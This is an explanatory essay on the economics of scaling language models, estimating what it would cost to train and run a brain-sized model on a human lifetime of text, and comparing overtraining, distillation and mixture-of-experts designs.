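Training a brain-sized model on a human lifetime of words would cost surprisingly little, but running it would be expensive. Training cost depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the small amount of text would offset the huge number of parameters. But the model would use those parameters again for every token it later read or wrote. Developers with millions of users usually prefer smaller models trained on more text, because these cost less to run.

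### The price of replacing text with parameters

The corrected Chinchilla equation gives an exchange rate between parameters and text. In a compute-optimal model, the size term is β/α times the data term, or about 1.05 times. Cutting the text by a factor of f multiplies the data term by f^β. To keep the loss the same, the size term has to shrink by as much as the data term grew, so the number of parameters must rise by a factor of

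[(β/α) / (1 + β/α − f^β)]^(1/α)

Dividing that factor by f gives the change in training computation. The table uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Its last column applies them to a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla.

| Text used | Parameters needed | Training computation | New size of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 180 billion |
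| A third | 6.2 times | 2.1 times | 440 billion |
| A quarter | 17 times | 4.3 times | 1.2 trillion |
| A fifth | 62 times | 12 times | 4.4 trillion |
| A sixth | 450 times | 75 times | 31 trillion |
| A seventh | 240,000 times | 35,000 times | 17,000 trillion |

Halving the text takes about 26 percent more computation, a modest increase if only training matters. The computation needed then rises steeply as the text approaches the data floor, and if the text is cut by more than a factor of about 7.1, no number of parameters is enough.

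The first few rows are fairly reliable. With DeepMind's original constants, using a quarter of the text takes 13 times the parameters instead of 17. The last row is very uncertain, because the original constants put the limit on cutting text at 8.5-fold and would allow a sevenfold cut with about 550 times the parameters.

Growth in computing power could provide much of the extra computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. At that rate, the 4.3-fold increase in computation needed to use a quarter of the text would take about a year, the 75-fold increase three years, and the 35,000-fold increase seven and a half years.

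But they can make this saving only once. Under compute-optimal training, four times the computation requires about twice the text, so demand for text would double every year. A sevenfold saving would cover about three years of that growth.

Developers can substitute computation for new text in other ways, such as repeating text or having a model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value falls as developers add more of these tokens, and the fitted law implies that they are a worse substitute for new text in larger models. That is discouraging for a brain-sized model, but such a model would be about 170,000 times as large as the largest one tested, so the law may not hold for it.

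### Training on a human lifetime of words

At six operations per parameter per token, a single pass over 200 million tokens by a model with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, takes

6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

By the same rule, GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so this pass would need less than half as much computation. The brain-sized model would have about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but would be trained on 1/1,500 as much text.

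Training on the text only once would waste most of its value. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models did best with eight epochs when used alone and about sixteen when used in an ensemble. The table compares several plans with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, counting only its active parameters.

| Plan for a 100-trillion-parameter model | Operations | Compared with V4-Pro |
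|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch on 200 million tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1/80 |
| 16 epochs on 200 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1/5 |
| Ensemble of five, 16 epochs each | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | About equal |
| The same ensemble on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| 960 epochs on 200 million tokens, as many as the longest *q0* run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 times |

Even the elaborate plans are within about a factor of ten of a model that a company has already trained.

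Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. During training, computers usually store about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself, the direction in which to adjust it, and running averages that steady the adjustments. A model with 100 trillion parameters would therefore need 1,600 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip built for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding all of this would take about 11,000 of them.

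Each of those chips performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts typical use during training at 40 to 60 percent of that peak. At 40 percent, one epoch would take about seven hours, and training all five members of the ensemble one after another would take about 25 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, this would cost roughly $20 million.

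The real bill would probably be several times higher. With half a million tokens in each batch, an epoch has only 400 steps, and 11,000 chips sharing such small batches would spend much of their time waiting for one another. Finding good settings for the learning rate and weight decay at a size nobody has tried would add to the cost. A large AI company could still afford it, but the model would probably fall short of Chinchilla because there is so little text to train it on.

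### Running a model the size of a brain

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A dense model of this size would use all its parameters for every token, so each token would take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 2,000 times as many as V4-Pro needs.

Using the model would soon take more computation in total than training it. Training takes three times as many operations per token as use, so the totals are equal once the model has served three times as many tokens as it processed in training. Sixteen epochs on 200 million tokens come to 3.2 billion, so the model would reach that point after serving 9.6 billion. Popular models can handle billions of tokens a day, according to Sardana and colleagues, so it could get there within days.

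Counting operations underestimates the cost of using a model. A model can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Sardana and colleagues note that chips may reach only about 1 percent of their peak speed as a result. At the same assumed $3 an hour, a 1,000-token answer from the brain-sized model would cost about 40 cents at 40 percent of peak speed and about $17 at 1 percent. Serving many people at once brings the cost closer to 40 cents, because one fetch of the parameters can serve all of them. Storing the parameters with less precision also lowers the cost.

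At 4 bits per parameter, 100 trillion parameters take up 50 terabytes. Just holding them would require about 350 H200s, or 1,400 at the more usual 16 bits. An ensemble of five would need five times as many chips and five times the computation per token.

A model this large couldn't run on a personal device or in a vehicle. Its parameters would fill the memory of the onboard computers in more than 3,000 Teslas. A car also has to react at once, even where it has no signal, so it can't rely on a distant data center for steering. The onboard computer therefore limits the size of a driving model, however much the developer spends on training.

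### Why developers choose small models and more text

Sardana and colleagues turned the Chinchilla problem around. Instead of fixing the training budget, they fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to reach it, counting both training and expected use. They minimized

6 × N × D + 2 × N × U

where D is the number of training tokens and U is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. If U is zero, the answer is the ordinary compute-optimal model. As U grows, it becomes worth training a smaller model on more text, because the developer pays for the extra training once and saves on every later token.

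Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text minimizes total computation, reducing it by 28 percent. The adjustment is small when little use is expected. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model that will serve 100 billion tokens, the model that needs the least computation has 6 billion parameters and is trained on 18 percent more text.

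Models write answers slowly, which strengthens the case for small models. For a model of Chinchilla's size that serves 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal design uses only 1.3 percent more operations than the best alternative, but it was 36 percent more expensive when Sardana and colleagues counted the actual cost of the hardware.

This advice takes models far outside the range that DeepMind tested, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model reached 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or less. The loss kept falling throughout, but at the high ratios it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict.

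Their fits also include the result most favorable to the idea that size can replace text. Using only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they found an α of 0.08 and a β of 0.13. With those values, making a compute-optimal model larger would reduce the text it needs by a factor of up to about 1,700, enough to bring Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens below a billion.

The result is very fragile, however. Including the longer runs changes the exponents to 0.18 and 0.24 and cuts the largest saving to 34-fold, so Chinchilla would still need about 40 billion tokens. The more favorable fit also implies an irreducible loss of only 0.17 nats, which is hard to believe for ordinary text. And every run had at least 10 tokens per parameter, so the runs can't reliably show what would happen with a brain-sized model trained on 200 million tokens, which would have only 0.000002 tokens per parameter.

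Developers have moved steadily toward overtraining. Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter, seven times the compute-optimal ratio, and trained the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Alibaba's more recent Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) puts the model's training text at about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 1,200 per parameter or 11,000 per active parameter.

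The best model size is smaller still if the model can attempt each problem several times. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Those ten attempts take as much computation as one attempt by a model with ten times as many parameters. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this effect to the scaling law using 106 trained models. For a fixed amount of computation in use, the best model was much smaller and more overtrained than one that followed the Chinchilla advice. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and their tests were simple. The method also works only if someone can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

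### Do the costs make the calculation pointless?

A company choosing its next product has little reason to care how much text a model with 100 trillion parameters would need, because such a model would be too impractical. Making a model ten times larger reduces the text needed for training, a one-time saving, but makes every answer about ten times as expensive.

But the calculation is also a test of whether size could explain how people learn from so few words, and the price of computer chips doesn't affect the answer. The 350 H200s that could hold the model would draw about 250 kilowatts at full power, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Brains can apparently run 100 trillion connections on so little power because their hardware is different.

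Some uses would still justify the cost. Even $17 would be a good price for an answer that solved an important research problem. A developer might also need the huge model only during training, if a smaller one could then learn most of its abilities.

### Distilling the large model into a small one

Distillation makes that possible, at least on a small scale. Kim and colleagues started with an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. They used the ensemble to generate new text without a prompt, then trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original training text.

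The new model had a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of its size trained on the original text alone. It was an eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that single model. Its loss was also lower than 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model trained with strong weight decay.

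A large teacher may not always be necessary. When the researchers used one 300-million-parameter model to teach another of the same size, the student did better than its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43-nat limit. Mixing in the original text was important because models trained only on other models' output can get worse.

Distillation removes much of the objection about running costs, but a brain-sized model would have to shrink far more than eightfold. Going from 100 trillion parameters to the 32 billion that might fit in a Tesla would be a 3,000-fold reduction, and nobody has shown how much of the benefit would remain.

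Writing the student's text would also take a lot of computation. The brain-sized model would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to write a trillion tokens, about 20 times the computation used to train V4-Pro. Ten billion tokens would take only a fifth of V4-Pro's training computation, but might be too few to teach a small model everything the large one had learned.

### Using only part of the model for each token

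A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation in a different way. In each layer, it replaces one large block of parameters with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The computation needed for training and use then depends mainly on the active parameters, which are those used for each token, while the total number of parameters can be much larger.

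V4-Pro activates about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. A 100-trillion-parameter model that activated the same proportion would use about 3 trillion per token, which cuts the computation 33-fold. The 1,000-token answer would cost between about 1 cent and 50 cents. The model would still need 50 terabytes of memory, because the router could select any expert next.

With plenty of text, sparser models do better for the same computation. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that as they reduced the share of active experts, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), the loss kept falling as the share of active experts dropped to 0.8 percent, the lowest tested, and the advantage of sparser models grew with the computing budget. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*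 (2025) reports that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models get larger.

The best design depends on the hardware. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) also found that the sparsest design they considered, with 1.5 percent of its parameters active, was the best in theory. But when they worked out what four servers could train in five days, including the time chips spend exchanging data, a less sparse design reached a loss 0.031 nats lower.

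These results are about computation and don't show that sparse models need less text. In the experiments by Abnar and colleagues, part of the advantage came from using the saved computation to train on more tokens, which a learner limited to a human lifetime of words can't do.

Sparse models look less promising when text is scarce. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters and varied how often the text repeated. Among models with 80 million active parameters, the dense ones could repeat their text about eight times with little harm, while repetition began to harm the sparse ones at four. By 32 repetitions, the sparse models had gone from outperforming the dense ones to doing worse. The harm depended on total parameters, so a sparse model overfits somewhat like a dense model with the same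 total number of parameters.

The router seems to contribute to the problem. It settles early in training on which tokens go to which expert, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the text. Jha and colleagues found that strong regularization helped a great deal. With enough dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), their sparse models beat the dense ones even at 64 repetitions, though no method did as well as training on new text.

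Repeating training data a few times does little harm. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found that sparse models beat dense ones with the same total parameters, computation and data, and that training two or three times on 114 billion tokens was almost as good as training once on 309 billion. But both datasets are more than 100 times the largest human budget.

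Sparse models may also gain more in memory than in reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the loss fell and answers to trivia questions improved. Scores on grade-school math problems improved at first, then got worse even as the loss kept falling. Math scores were best at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning and when the models used extra computation to answer.

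A brain-sized model trained on 200 million tokens would have one ten-millionth of that ratio. Nakamura and colleagues used ordinary weight decay, so better regularization might change the best ratio. Even so, their result suggests that a huge sparse model could reach a low loss and still reason poorly.

### Spreading the cost of training over billions of uses

For many jobs, developers don't need a model that learns as efficiently as a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines someone who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because they would be near retirement by the time they finished and could then do only one job at a time. A model can read the same code quickly, and the developer can run as many copies as customers will pay for.

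Training a model inefficiently on a lot of data makes much more financial sense than building a much larger one that learns from less. If a model and its data cost $1 billion and people use it 10 billion times, training adds 10 cents to each use. A much larger model that learned from a tenth of the data might save a few cents of that, but every answer would cost more to produce. Patel takes AI companies' rapidly growing revenue as evidence that training models on common tasks is worth a great deal, however inefficiently they learn.

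He doesn't think this covers all work. Some jobs regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data, and he includes software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

### Where data is scarce enough to justify a larger model

Using a larger model to reduce the training text needed saves money only if that text costs more than the extra computing. For a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that will serve as many tokens as it trained on, halving the training text requires a larger model that takes 1.3 times as much computation to train and costs 2.5 times as much to use. By a rough calculation at the assumed chip price, the extra computing costs about $1.30 per million tokens of text saved, or about $36 if the chips run at 1 percent of their peak speed whenever the model is in use.

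Web text costs developers very little, so training a larger model to need less of it is rarely worthwhile. Expert writing costs much more, about $75,000 per million tokens if the writer earns $100 an hour and produces 1,000 words in that time. At that price, a larger model could pay for itself even if it served hundreds of times as many tokens as it trained on. The comparison is loose because developers usually add expert examples after general training, and a different scaling law applies at that stage.

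Such a model makes the most sense where data is expensive and the model will have few uses. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several cases. Many companies refuse to let AI developers train on their private records because competitors might benefit. One solution is to train a model on a single company's data and use it only there. That company's model has little data to learn from and relatively few uses over which to spread its upfront cost, so learning efficiently matters more and the cost of each answer matters less.

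Data on skills specific to one role is scarce in the same way, since there may be only one person to learn from. But Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a common job recorded their work for four months, a developer would have about 300 years of experience to train on.

Training data is also scarce for new ideas. Models can learn today's AI methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them, but a technique invented last week has no textbooks or tutorials. A model could write its own practice material, though Forethought expects the extra work to slow progress somewhat.

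Training data is scarce in robotics, but robots can't always run a larger model. Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own. A factory robot could perhaps rely on a large model in a nearby data center. A robot that has to carry its own computer faces the same limit as a car, so its developer would need to distill the large model or find a better learning method.
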